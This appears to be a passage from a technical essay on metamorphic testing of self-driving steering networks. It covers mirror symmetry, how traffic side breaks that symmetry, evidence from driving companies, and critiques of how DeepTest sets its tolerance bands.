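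The last expression is what the same camera would record for a point at −X + 2c. The flipped image therefore shows the mirrored road moved 2c to the right. A correct model should steer right to get back to the middle of the lane.

With the camera 10 cm off centre, the road appears 20 cm too far to the right. If the model aims for the middle of the lane 20 m ahead, it needs an arc with a radius of 1,000 m, or about 0.16 degrees of road-wheel angle for a wheelbase of 2.8 m. This is added to the angle the bend requires, so the sum f(x) + f(Tx) is off by roughly the same amount on every road. A camera half a metre off centre gives 0.8 degrees, which would take up most of a one-degree band. The steering offset is four times as large if the model aims 10 m ahead instead of 20 m.

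A tester who knows the offset can centre the band on it instead of on zero. Testers can also correct the image. On a flat road, the required sideways shift is proportional to the distance below the horizon in the image, so slanting the lower part of the picture puts the road surface in the right place, but it distorts anything upright, such as other cars.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues had the same problem in *MirrorDuo* (2026), where they trained robot arms on mirrored pairs of images and movements. When the camera was off centre, they shifted the image so that the robot's hand lay on the axis of the flip.

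### Scenes that are their own mirror image

Some images don't change when flipped. For such an image Tx = x, so the mirror relation gives

f(x) = f(Tx) = −f(x)

and f(x) must be zero. On an empty, straight road with the car in the middle of its lane, zero is the right answer. If a box lies in the middle of the road, or the road forks evenly to the left and right, zero means driving straight on.

A tolerance band changes this only a little, because it allows at most ε/2 of steering, as it does for a model that always outputs the same angle. With a one-degree band, that much steering moves the car about 60 cm sideways over 20 m, well short of the 1.5 m needed to pass the stopped van in the earlier example.

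*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) discusses the general result that an equivariant function's output must have at least the symmetry of its input. Its simplest example is the curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which has two lowest points, at −1 and 1. A network that respects the reflection can't return either one, so it returns their average, 0, which is the highest point between them. Driving straight at the box is a similar average of two good answers.

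The problem also affects images that are only nearly symmetric. It therefore remains even though no photograph is perfectly symmetric and a car that moves a few centimetres to one side will receive a less symmetric image next. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023), a study of simulated robots, calls symmetric situations "neutral states" and points out that neighbouring states are affected too, because neural networks are continuous functions. If a model steers 3.5 degrees right for a box 5 cm to the left of centre, the mirror relation requires 3.5 degrees left for a box 5 cm to the right. The output must change by seven degrees while the box moves 10 cm. A network whose output changes more gradually will steer too little for both boxes.

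Any model that steers around obstacles must switch sides suddenly at some box position, since it should pass to the right of a box on the far left and to the left of a box on the far right. The mirror relation only requires the switch to happen exactly in the middle. A driver who always passes a central box on the left is behaving sensibly but violates the relation, by seven degrees in this example. The relation is therefore false for such scenes, and a tester who uses it should leave them out or change what the model outputs.

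### Breaking the tie

The right change depends on why the tie exists. In *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Lawrence, Xie and Smidt distinguish cases where the input lacks information from cases where several answers are equally good. A fork is usually the first kind, because the image doesn't show the driver's destination, while a box in the road may be the second kind.

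If information is missing, the designer can add it as an input. Let s be a route instruction, with +1 for left and −1 for right. The mirror relation becomes

f(Tx, −s) = −f(x, s)

At a symmetric fork, this requires only that the model steer as far left for "left" as it steers right for "right". The tester has to reverse the instruction along with the image, because otherwise the relation would require a right turn in response to "left". *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) applies the same idea to walking robots. A symmetric controller can't make a robot standing with its feet together lift just one foot, so the controller also receives a clock signal that differs between the pose and its mirror image.

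Designers don't always know which input is missing. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to learn it from the training error, using a network that has to deform a square into a rectangle. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) instead adds one fixed input that lowers the network's symmetry everywhere. In a car, this could be a permanent "pass on the left" setting. It would determine which way the car steers around the box, but mirroring an image would no longer be guaranteed to reverse the sign of the steering angle, even on bends.

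When both answers are equally good, the model can choose at random. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equivariant function with an equivariant distribution. For a mirror symmetry, this amounts to tossing a coin and giving the result to the network as an extra input. The car then passes the box on the left or right with equal probability. These probabilities satisfy the mirror relation at the box, although no single output does.

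The tester therefore runs the model many times on both images and checks that it steers left on the original about as often as it steers right on the flipped one. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) uses mirroring in this way for models that predict where people will move, and evaluates the whole distribution of predicted paths.

Choosing left or right at random in every frame would be dangerous, because the car would jerk from side to side and on average go straight. The model has to remember its choice, but memory alone doesn't break the tie. The network in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) receives its last four steering commands as inputs. If all four are zero and the scene is symmetric, the next command is also zero, and so is every later one until something outside the network disturbs the symmetry. Once the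 tractor has begun to turn left, the earlier commands can help keep it turning left.

The last option is for the model to output several paths. One path to the left of the box and one to the right form a set that is its own mirror image, so the model can satisfy the relation and still offer a way round the box. The tester then pairs each path for the flipped image with the reflection of a path for the original. The car still has to follow one path, and the software that picks it faces the same tie.

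### Can a network tell that an image is mirrored?

The geometric argument establishes what a correct model should do with a mirrored road, but a flipped photograph may not look like a real one. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the difference by training networks to tell photographs from their mirror images, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They used 700,000 Instagram pictures of people and also tested the networks on a more general collection from Flickr.

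| Training pictures | Preparation | Correct on Instagram | Correct on Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Shrunk to a fixed size | 92% | 57% |
| All | Cropped at random | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | Cropped at random | 74% | 55% |

Writing was the strongest cue. Without it, the networks relied on cues such as watches (which people mostly wear on the left wrist), shirt collars (which button on a consistent side) and how people hold their phones. On portraits, a network was right 81% of the time. Lin and colleagues suspect that hair is part of the reason, since about two thirds of the people whose parting they could see parted their hair in the same direction.

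The drop from 92% to 80% has a different cause. Digital cameras reconstruct colours from a patterned sensor and then compress the picture, and both steps can leave traces that differ between left and right, which people can't see but a network can use. Random cropping removes the traces left by either step alone, but not those left by the two combined.

None of these pictures came from a driving dataset, so the percentages don't carry over to road scenes. The weak results on Flickr suggest that ordinary scenes contain fewer cues to mirroring than pictures of people. But roads are full of writing, on signs, number plates and asphalt, and the side on which traffic drives is a cue that portraits lack. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on a street, which a flip makes unreadable. Its models avoid this problem because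 they take a map of labelled areas as input instead of a photograph.

The car will never encounter a flipped road scene with backwards writing, so the relation is extrinsic there, in Wang and colleagues' terms. If a model violates it, the cause may be a real bias toward one direction or the unfamiliarity of the image. A tester with a simulator can separate the two by mirroring the road layout and leaving the signs readable.

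Zhuang and colleagues' robot experiments suggest how much unfamiliar images can matter. They trained a robot on one side of a table and tested it on the other. The task was almost perfectly symmetric, but mirroring the images put the robot's wrist on the wrong side of the picture. In one task, a standard network trained with mirrored data succeeded 86% of the time on the original side and 46% on the other. When they laid random pictures over the training images and used a vision network already trained on other photographs, the rates rose to 95% and 93%. In a second task, the rates with the same additions were 62% and 33%.

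They also tried a network with the mirror symmetry built into each step of its calculation. Without mirrored training data, it never succeeded on the other side. They attribute this to the random noise that the method adds at each step, but that can't be the whole explanation. The noise is as likely to push left as right, so it should preserve the symmetry of the distribution. If the pictures had been exact mirror images, the network should have succeeded about equally often on both sides. The misplaced wrist seems a more likely cause.

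### Flipping in training

Most engineers flip driving images to get more training data. A recorded drive often has more bends in one direction, especially on a circular track, and a network trained on it may learn to favour that direction. NVIDIA's engineers shifted and rotated their images to teach the network to recover from mistakes. Flipping became common in projects with the Udacity data and simulators. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Pattern Prediction* (2023) doubled the Udacity dataset by flipping every image and changing the sign of the steering angle. *AutoDRIVE* (2022), which describes a platform for small self-driving cars, flipped each image with a probability of 50%.

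*Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) also flipped images with a 50% chance, but only those from the centre camera. Many training cars also have cameras on the left and right. Engineers treat a picture from the left camera as if the car had drifted left, and add a rightward correction to the recorded angle. Flipping makes the picture look as if it came from the right camera, so the correction now points the wrong way. If the side cameras are placed symmetrically, engineers can avoid this by adding the correction first and then changing the sign of the total.

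Other methods add similar variety without mirroring the writing in images. The simulator data that Ayerdi and colleagues used for NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network includes 16,542 images from driving round a track and 15,696 from driving round it in the opposite direction, which turns left bends into right ones. The planner *DriveSuprim* (2025) creates extra data by rotating the view and turning the human driver's path by the same angle in the opposite direction. This relation is also an equivariance, but it does not swap left and right.

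A designer can also make the relation exact. Oksanen's tractor network uses the formula

u = tanh(½(f(o) − f(ō)))

where o is the input, which describes the path ahead and the state of the steering, ō is its mirror image, and u is the command for how fast to turn the wheels. Exchanging o and ō reverses the sign of u, whatever f is, and any constant bias in f cancels out. Versions of this network steered a real tractor without anyone having to intervene. The same construction works for any steering model that can run twice per image. Such a model passes every mirror test with no error at all, even if f is useless, so the test can only reveal mistakes in the code that does the flipping.

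### Measured departures

Training on flipped images encourages the relation but doesn't guarantee it, so measuring the departure |f(x) + f(Tx)| can still be informative. Ayerdi and colleagues measured it on a small rover that followed coloured tape round a laboratory floor. They raised an alarm when the departure, smoothed over ten images, exceeded a limit set from normal laps on the first of two circuits.

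On other normal laps of that circuit, the mirror relation raised no false alarms. On the second circuit it raised three, while the four invariance relations (for brightness, contrast, noise and blur) raised none. The second circuit had broken lines and an extra line on the inside, which may have made its images harder to interpret when flipped.

The mirror relation was also the best at finding faulty networks. Ayerdi and colleagues damaged the rover's network in several ways, for instance by giving some training images random steering angles. In all 60 recordings in which a damaged network drove the rover off the track, the mirror relation raised an alarm beforehand, compared with 77% to 83% for the four invariance relations. This makes sense for a fault that pulls the steering to one side, since invariance tests miss constant errors.

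The result didn't carry over to the DAVE-2 network in a simulator. There the mirror relation caught 43% of the failures of damaged networks, the lowest rate of the five relations, while increased contrast caught 88%. The mirror relation did best on failures caused by bad weather and darkness, catching 54% of them.

On the rover's first circuit, the mirror relation also raised alarms on 53% of the laps that mildly damaged networks completed without leaving the track. Ayerdi and colleagues count these as false alarms because they aim to predict when the car will leave the road. A tester looking for faults in the network would count many of them as successes, since these networks were damaged.

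## Mirrored images and the side of the road

Cars in Boston drive on the right. If a tester mirrors a photograph taken from one of them, the car appears to be on the left. It should stay there if the road is in a country with left-hand traffic, such as Singapore, but if the road is in Boston, it should move back to the right as soon as that is safe.

The mirror relation requires the car to stay where it is, so it quietly assumes left-hand traffic in the flipped picture.

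The image alone is often not enough to tell which country it shows. Flipping an image of a busy street also moves the oncoming cars, parked cars and signs to the other side, so apart from the writing it looks like an ordinary street in a left-hand-traffic country. A flip moves an American yellow centre line from the driver's left to the driver's right, but drivers in Japan also have yellow centre lines on their right. An empty rural road without markings provides no clues at all.

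### Adding the traffic side to the relation

The repair is to make the traffic side an input. Let s be +1 for right-hand traffic and −1 for left-hand traffic, and let f(x, s) be the steering for image x. The mirror relation becomes

f(Tx, −s) = −f(x, s)

This relation has the same form as the one for a fork in the road. If a model also receives a route instruction r, the tester has to reverse both r and s, so that f(Tx, −r, −s) = −f(x, r, s).

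The plain mirror relation keeps s fixed and requires f(Tx, s) = −f(x, s). A correct model can violate it, and the joint relation gives the size of the violation. Swapping s and −s in the joint relation gives f(Tx, s) = −f(x, −s), so

f(Tx, s) + f(x, s) = f(x, s) − f(x, −s)

The right-hand side is how much the correct steering for the original image would change if the country started driving on the other side of the road, as Sweden did in 1967. The plain relation holds exactly where this change is within the tolerance band. A tester can therefore judge a scene from the original image alone, by asking whether a good driver would steer differently there after the switch.

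A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a straight, unmarked road 6 m wide, with its centre 1.5 m to the right of the middle. In right-hand traffic, it should go straight on. In left-hand traffic, it should move 3 m to the left, which takes about 2 degrees of road-wheel angle if done smoothly over 40 m. A correct model therefore violates the plain relation by about 2 degrees and fails a test with a one-degree tolerance.

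The joint relation also requires the two countries' traffic laws to be mirror images of each other. Laws about a car's position on the road nearly always are. But at a junction without signs or lights, drivers in both Germany and Australia give way to traffic from the right, even though Australians drive on the left. If the Australian rule mirrored the German one, Australians would give way to traffic from the left. A joint relation for braking at such junctions would therefore be false, although the one for steering along a lane would still be true.

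### Six scenes

In the table, the source image comes from a country with right-hand traffic. The third column gives the correct response to the flipped image if the law flips with it, and the fourth gives the correct response if the law stays the same.

| Scene | Source image | Flipped, left-hand traffic | Flipped, right-hand traffic | Plain relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty single-lane road, bending right | 4° right | 4° left | 4° left | True |
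| Straight two-way road without markings | Straight on | Straight on | About 2° right, to change sides | False |
| Entering a roundabout | Right, then anticlockwise | Left, then clockwise | Right, then anticlockwise | False |
| Stopped van in the car's lane, nothing coming | Left round the van, then back | Right round the van, then back | Right, and stay there | True at first |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | Left, into the far lane of the side road | Right, into the far lane | Right, into the near lane | True for the direction only |
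| Arrow sign for "keep right" at a traffic island | Right of the island | Left of the island | Right of the island | False |

The geometric argument applies only to an empty single-lane road. If another car approaches, British drivers pull over to the left and American drivers to the right.

The roundabout produces the largest violation. An ordinary car needs about 8 degrees of road-wheel angle on a curve with a 20 m radius. If the law stays the same, the car should steer 8 degrees right in both the source and the flipped image, so a correct model violates the plain relation by 16 degrees.

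For the stopped van, the car in the flipped image should first steer right under either law, so a network that predicts one steering angle can satisfy the plain relation. But a model that plans several seconds ahead must also predict whether the car returns to the left afterwards, which depends on the law.

The turn across traffic is similar. The car turns right whether traffic keeps left or right, but it ends up in different lanes of the side road. The timing can also differ, because a right turn crosses the normal path of oncoming cars only in left-hand traffic.

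Arrows on signs are more likely than writing to stay valid when mirrored. A mirrored "keep right" arrow is a valid "keep left" arrow in a country that drives on the left, but a mirrored "STOP" is not a word anywhere. *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of traffic-sign recognition, found that adding flipped pictures to the training data lowered average accuracy by more than 6.5%, mainly because signs are asymmetric. Some of those pictures were also upside down, so mirroring alone may lower accuracy less.

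### Cars for one traffic side, and cars for both

A car used only in the United States always has s = +1. It will almost never encounter a street where traffic drives on the left, so its response to one shows little about its safety, and the symmetry there is extrinsic. But the car is sometimes on the left of an ordinary American road, for example after passing a parked van, and the plain relation is then false on an input that occurs in use.

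The common practice of training on flipped images therefore needs care. The flipped images show a car on the left, paired with steering that keeps it there. Training on them without s does little to teach a network to return to the right on an unmarked road. The problem is worse if the car drifts into the middle, because the image is then its own mirror image and the plain relation requires the car to go straight on, towards any oncoming traffic. The joint relation only requires the car to move as far right in Boston as it would move left in Singapore.

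A car that drives in both left-driving and right-driving countries has to infer the traffic side s or receive it as an input. It can usually infer s from other traffic, but on an empty road it would have to remember what it saw earlier. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (2023) describes a driving model that instead receives the car's location as an input. In the simulator described in *TerraZero* (2026), the map's lane geometry encodes the traffic side.

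The tester's job depends on where the model gets s:

- If a map with lane directions is part of the input, mirroring the map also reverses s, so the plain and joint relations are the same.
- If the model relies on satellite positioning, the tester has a problem, since a mirrored Boston doesn't exist anywhere. A position in Singapore would reverse s but might also change the speed limit.
- If the model infers s from the image, flipping a busy street probably reverses s. On an empty, unmarked road, the test has no definite right answer.

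### What the companies report

Three companies have taken driving systems across the divide. (The trade press often calls left-hand-traffic countries "right-hand drive" markets, after the position of the steering wheel.)

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, developed its system in the United States. In *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024), it said the system would "learn and adapt to left-hand traffic" in Tokyo. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have been driving Waymo's cars there since April 2025 to collect data for this. By March 2026, according to a Waymo post, the cars were also driving themselves in Tokyo with crew members behind the wheel. The safety record cited in that post, over 300 million kilometres, comes from the United States, and the post gives no results for Tokyo. In October 2025, Waymo announced that it would also bring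 its service to London.

Wayve made the opposite switch, from the United Kingdom to San Francisco, in late 2024. The engineering magazine Ingenia writes that its AI "quickly adapted" to the other side of the road. In a March 2025 announcement carried by Automotive World, Wayve said the extra American data amounted to 500 hours, collected over eight weeks, and described the result as "approaching UK-equivalent performance". EV Magazine adds that pass rates rose significantly as the data grew from 10 hours to 500. These are the most specific claims from any of the three companies, but without the pass rates, outsiders can't tell how much the system could already do on the first day.

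Wayve has since claimed to drive in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without tuning the system for each one. Its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan repeats this claim on a page that also says the training data came from over 70 countries. That data probably includes traffic on both sides of the road, so success in a new city doesn't show that the system can switch to an unfamiliar side. The robotaxi service that Uber and Wayve launched in London in September 2026 doesn't show this either, because London is Wayve's home city. CBS News reported that the service still had humans behind the wheel.

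Tesla released its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025. DriveLife's *Tesla launches Full Self Driving today in New Zealand* (2025) calls them the first right-hand-drive markets where the public could use it. The car website zecar writes that local conditions "required significant retraining" but doesn't say how much data that took. Journalists from Chasing Cars tried a pre-release version in Brisbane and Sydney and were impressed, but a good test drive is weak evidence. The system also requires a driver to watch the road constantly.

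Commercial systems can evidently learn to drive on the other side of the road. The accounts of Waymo, Wayve and Tesla all involve new data or retraining, but none separates the effect of switching sides from the effects of new signs, junctions and driving habits.

### How much a reflection recovers

The joint relation also lets an engineer turn a model that drives on the right into one that drives on the left. Since f(x, −1) = −f(Tx, +1), the engineer can mirror a scene from Singapore, run the Boston model on it and reverse the steering. If the traffic side were the only difference between the cities, the model should drive about as well in Singapore as it does in Boston.

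Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran essentially this experiment in simulation. They trained one network to imitate Boston drivers and another to imitate Singapore drivers, using 3,200 recorded scenes from each city. The networks received the positions of lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles instead of camera images. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its goal within a nine-second scene.

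| Network trained in | Success at home | Success in the other city | Success in the other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring recovered 1.7 of the 13.5 percentage points that the Boston network lost (about an eighth) and 1.5 of the 18.8 that the Singapore network lost (about a twelfth). With 800 test scenes per city, part of this small gain could be due to chance.

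Driving on a different side of the road did cause some failures. In one scene, cars trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston, and two of them collided head-on after 3.6 seconds. But when the Boston network drove in Singapore, the car left the road in 36.0% of attempts and had a collision of any kind in 3.9%. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues point to Singapore's narrower lanes as one cause, and mirroring doesn't change lane width.

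These figures are not a general estimate of how well driving transfers under reflection, because both networks failed in more than 40% of scenes even on their home roads. A better driving network might lose less performance to narrow lanes, with a larger share of its loss coming from the change in traffic side.

The researchers recovered most of the loss without recordings of local drivers by letting copies of the Boston network practise together on maps of Singapore, with a reward for reaching goals and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Success rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on when they stopped training. Practice on Boston's own maps helped much less. When they moved the Boston network to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, practice on Pittsburgh's maps brought a comparable gain. A change of city therefore seems to require a lot of relearning even when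 traffic keeps to the same side.

*TerraZero* reports a much easier move from right-hand to left-hand traffic. Its networks learned entirely by practice, with a reward that included following the direction of the lane. One trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one whose training had included Singapore. Realism measures how closely simulated driving matches recorded human driving, and it can miss large failures. In the experiment by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, the Boston and Singapore networks scored 0.680 and 0.701 for realism in Singapore, although their success rates differed by 13 points. But *TerraZero* also reports high safety scores in Singapore, averaging 0.833 across five networks, four of which had trained only on right-hand traffic.

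The most likely explanation is that these networks had learned to follow the lane's direction, whereas imitating drivers in Boston teaches a network to keep right. The rule of following the lane's direction is the same in both countries, so it does not have to be mirrored. However, the network needs a map or some other source for that direction, because a camera image of an empty road may not show it.

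### Results with cameras

The evidence for camera-based systems is less clear. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the planner SparseDrive only on Boston data. The planner's average path error was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The city and the traffic side changed together, so separating their effects would require a test on mirrored images. The error also depends on how researchers measure it, since *RoCA* (2025) gives a SparseDrive baseline of 0.544 m for a transfer from Boston to Singapore.

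Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used flipped images in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*. They trained NVIDIA's steering network PilotNet on American data and tested it on Australian highways, then repeated the experiment with a deeper network, ResNet.

| Training | PilotNet, mean squared error | ResNet, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 359.57 |
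| Flipped American images | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American images, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Flipped American images, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

The study by Mehraban and colleagues is not a clean test of the mirror relation, because they don't state whether they reversed the recorded steering angles when they flipped the images. The network did much worse at driving on the left with flipped images, which they blame on reversed signs and other asymmetric features. But if they didn't reverse the angles, the network would have learned to steer right on left-hand bends. The results fit this possibility, because the predictions of both flipped networks were negatively correlated with the correct angles, at −0.47 and −0.55.

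The network trained on unflipped images also had a root-mean-square error of about 18.5 degrees, presumably measured at the steering wheel. That is far too large for the traffic side to explain on highways with mild curves, and differences between the cameras or cars seem a more likely cause. Further training on 30,000 Australian images removed nearly all of the error. Training first on flipped images reduced the remaining error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet, so flipping helped at most modestly once the network had local data.

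### Whether test results cross over

A tester may also want to know whether a model's results in Boston predict its results in Singapore. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this for six driving models in a preregistered test. They removed a pedestrian from real images, or darkened the images to resemble night, and measured how far each model's planned path moved. When the pedestrian was too far from the path to matter, removing them should not change the plan, which is an invariance relation.

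The models ranked in the same order on the two traffic sides, both on this relation and by how far they planned to drive. On each side, darkening the image also moved the plans more than removing the pedestrian did. The measured values differed between the sides, as did the verdict on whether seeing a pedestrian made a plan safer. The comparison used only 88 images from Boston and 148 from Singapore, and again the city changed along with the traffic side. Still, it suggests that a tester could use results from Boston to guess which model will be steadier in Singapore, but that a tolerance band chosen in Boston may not suit Singapore.

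## Tolerances set from the model's own error or from a fixed angle

Testing whether fog leaves the steering unchanged within a tolerance band requires choosing the band's width. The first studies of driving networks did this in two ways. DeepTest derived the width from the network's error on ordinary images, and DeepRoad used round numbers of degrees.

### The rule in DeepTest

Tian and colleagues rejected exact equality because it would raise many false alarms, but a very loose rule would miss many faults. As a compromise, they allowed errors on changed images somewhat larger than the network's usual errors:

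1. Run the network on the original images and calculate the mean squared error (MSE) of its steering angles against the human driver's.
2. Change an image, for example by adding fog, and run the network again.
3. Compare the new angle with the human's angle for the original image, and report a violation if the squared difference is more than λ times the MSE.

As a formula, the network passes on an image if

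(label − prediction on changed image)² ≤ λ · MSE

where the label is the human's angle. Taking square roots, the band is √λ times the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the MSE. With λ = 4, for example, the network may be wrong by twice its RMSE.

Some changes to an image also change the correct steering. If a tester rotates a photograph by 30 degrees, it is hard to say what the right angle is. Tian and colleagues therefore added a filter for simple changes such as blurring, brightening, rotating and shifting. They calculated the MSE over all images changed in the same way by the same amount, and used that change only if this MSE was within a limit ε of the original one. (Their ε limits an average over many images, so it isn't the width of a tolerance band.)

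They did not apply the filter to rain and fog, which they believed should not change the steering. They also did not use it for a guided search that combined several changes in one image, because it could not identify which change was responsible.

| λ | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Simple changes, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 23,391 |
| 3 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 2,414 |
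| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3 |

These are violations across three Udacity networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. The paper's text swaps the fog and rain counts at λ = 5, but its two tables agree on the figures above. Another entry, 4,884 simple violations at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05, must be a misprint, because a wider band can't produce more violations than the 3,376 counted at λ = 3.

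Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces violations by 69% for fog and 99% for rain, and nearly eliminates them for simple changes. The smaller reduction for fog may be due more to one network, Rambo, than to fog itself. At λ = 5, Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations, while Chauffeur produced 650 of the 741 rain violations.

Tian and colleagues say that testers can adjust λ, and they highlight the results for λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. Their main evidence for these values is a manual check of the 6,339 violations, in which they judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms. False alarms made up 8% of the violations from simple changes and under 1% of those from fog. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. They report no similar check of images that passed, so the 2% does not measure how many faults the rule missed.

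### Comparing with the human instead of the original output

The formula compares the network's steering for the changed image with the human's steering for the original. It doesn't include the network's steering for the original image, so it is an accuracy test on altered images rather than a metamorphic relation in the usual sense. It assumes that the human's answer still applies after the change. It also requires a human label for every source image, so a tester can't use it on unlabelled video.

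The two kinds of test can give opposite results. Suppose the band is 3 degrees and the human drove straight ahead:

| Network on original | Network in fog | Change | DeepTest's rule | Same steering within 3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° right | 4° right | 0° | Violation | Pass |
| 2.5° left | 2.5° right | 5° | Pass | Violation |
| 9° left | 1° left | 8° | Pass | Violation |

In the first row, the network was already wrong, and fog has no effect on it. In the second, fog swings the steering from one side of the human's angle to the other, but DeepTest's rule does not flag it. Even if both outputs are within the band, a swing of up to twice the band can pass. The third row is more favourable to DeepTest, because the network's steering improved.

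Cases like the first row probably weren't common in the study. Tian and colleagues report an average error of 0.41 on violating images but only 0.035 on their originals, so most of the large errors must have appeared after the change.

Even so, some violations would occur even if the change had no effect. If a network's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, 32% of its unaltered images would violate the rule at λ = 1, 2.5% at λ = 5 and 0.2% at λ = 10. On the 5,614 images of the Udacity test drive, 2.5% is about 142 images, but rain produced only 64 violations for Epoch and 27 for Rambo at λ = 5. If Tian and colleagues used the whole test drive and applied the formula as written, these counts may be no higher than on the unaltered images. A tester can check this by applying the same rule to the original images and comparing the counts.

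### Wider bands for worse networks

Because the band depends on the network's own error, a less accurate network gets a wider one. Tian and colleagues measured errors of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. Epoch had about a tenth as many rain violations as Chauffeur, but its band was also wider, so it isn't clear which network rain affected more. A developer could reduce violations by making a network less accurate on ordinary images.

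A few very bad predictions can have the same effect. Suppose a network is wrong by 1 degree on 99 images and by 30 degrees on one. Its MSE is about 10, so at λ = 5 the band is about 7 degrees. Without the bad image, it would be 2.2 degrees. The average absolute error is less sensitive to such outliers. Ul Haq and colleagues preferred it because it can be compared directly with individual steering angles.

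The band also depends on who measures the error. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) lists an RMSE for Chauffeur of 0.058 from Udacity's leaderboard and 0.092 from its own measurement. On the scale that Tian and colleagues used, where 1 equals 25 degrees, λ = 5 gives a band of 3.2 degrees with the leaderboard's RMSE and 5.1 degrees with the paper's own.

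The filter has a similar problem, because it removes the changes that increase the network's error most. Tian and colleagues reported that before they retrained Epoch on altered images, its error was 0.10 on unaltered images, 0.13 in rain and 0.18 in fog. Fog therefore increased the error by 0.08, which is more than the largest ε they tried, 0.05. If they had applied the filter to fog, it would have excluded fog for Epoch at every ε they tried, because Epoch handled fog badly.

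They avoided this by reasoning that rain and fog shouldn't change the steering. This reasoning is a better basis for choosing transformations than the filter because it depends on the road, not on the network under test. For rotations and shifts, a tester could similarly use the camera's geometry to calculate how much the correct steering angle changes.

### Mean squared or root-mean-square error?

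Tian and colleagues list all these errors as MSEs. If they are, the band at λ = 5 is 12.5 degrees for Rambo and 17.7 degrees for Epoch on their scale. Ul Haq and colleagues, who used the same scale, treated anything above 3 degrees as a real bend, so a band of 12.5 degrees would allow a network to steer sharply on a straight road.

However, the errors are almost certainly mislabelled RMSEs. The paper's "reported" errors of 0.06 for Rambo and Chauffeur come from the Udacity contest, which used RMSE (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019, *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*). Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give Rambo's RMSE as 0.056. This and Chauffeur's leaderboard figure of 0.058 both round to 0.06.

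Du and colleagues calculated that a model that always outputs a steering angle of zero has an RMSE of 0.2076 on the test images, which is an MSE of 0.043. A network with an MSE of 0.06 would do worse than this model, yet Rambo finished second in the contest and Chauffeur third, which suggests that the reported figures are RMSEs. Tian and colleagues' own measurements are close to those figures, so they are probably RMSEs too.

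This makes a large difference to the band:

| λ | Rambo, if 0.05 is the MSE | Rambo, if 0.05 is the RMSE | Epoch, if 0.10 is the MSE | Epoch, if 0.10 is the RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6° | 1.3° | 7.9° | 2.5° |
| 5 | 12.5° | 2.8° | 17.7° | 5.6° |
| 10 | 17.7° | 4.0° | 25.0° | 7.9° |

If the mistake was only in the name, the RMSE columns show the bands that Tian and colleagues used. But they may also have put 0.05 and 0.10 into the formula as if they were MSEs, which would produce the wider bands. It is unclear from the paper which they did. In the worst case, at λ = 10, Epoch could steer to full lock on a straight road and still pass.

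### What the steering values measure

The conversion to degrees is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues' road-wheel reading has some support from *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), which also describes the values as scaled by 1/25. Du and colleagues instead describe them as the inverse of the turning radius in metres. That can't be right, because a value of 0.2 would then mean a radius of 5 metres, about as tight as an ordinary car can turn.

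The road-wheel reading has a less obvious problem. In Luu and colleagues' experiments on Udacity images, 24.1% of the images had a steering value above 0.2. If 1 means 25 degrees, the road wheels in those images were turned more than 5 degrees, which would put a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase on a bend with a radius of less than about 32 m. At 50 km/h, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about 0.6 g to take such a bend, close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. *DeepRoad* describes its Udacity videos as highway driving, and it seems very unlikely that bends this sharp make up nearly a quarter of a highway drive.

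The values make more sense as steering-wheel angles in radians. A value of 0.2 is then 11.5 degrees at the steering wheel and, with the Lincoln MKZ's steering ratio of 14.8, about 0.8 degrees at the road wheels, which gives a bend with a radius of about 200 m. This is only a plausibility argument, but if this reading is correct, DeepTest's band of 2.8 degrees for Rambo would be about 0.4 degrees at the road wheels, and Luu and colleagues' band of 0.08 would be about 0.3 degrees.

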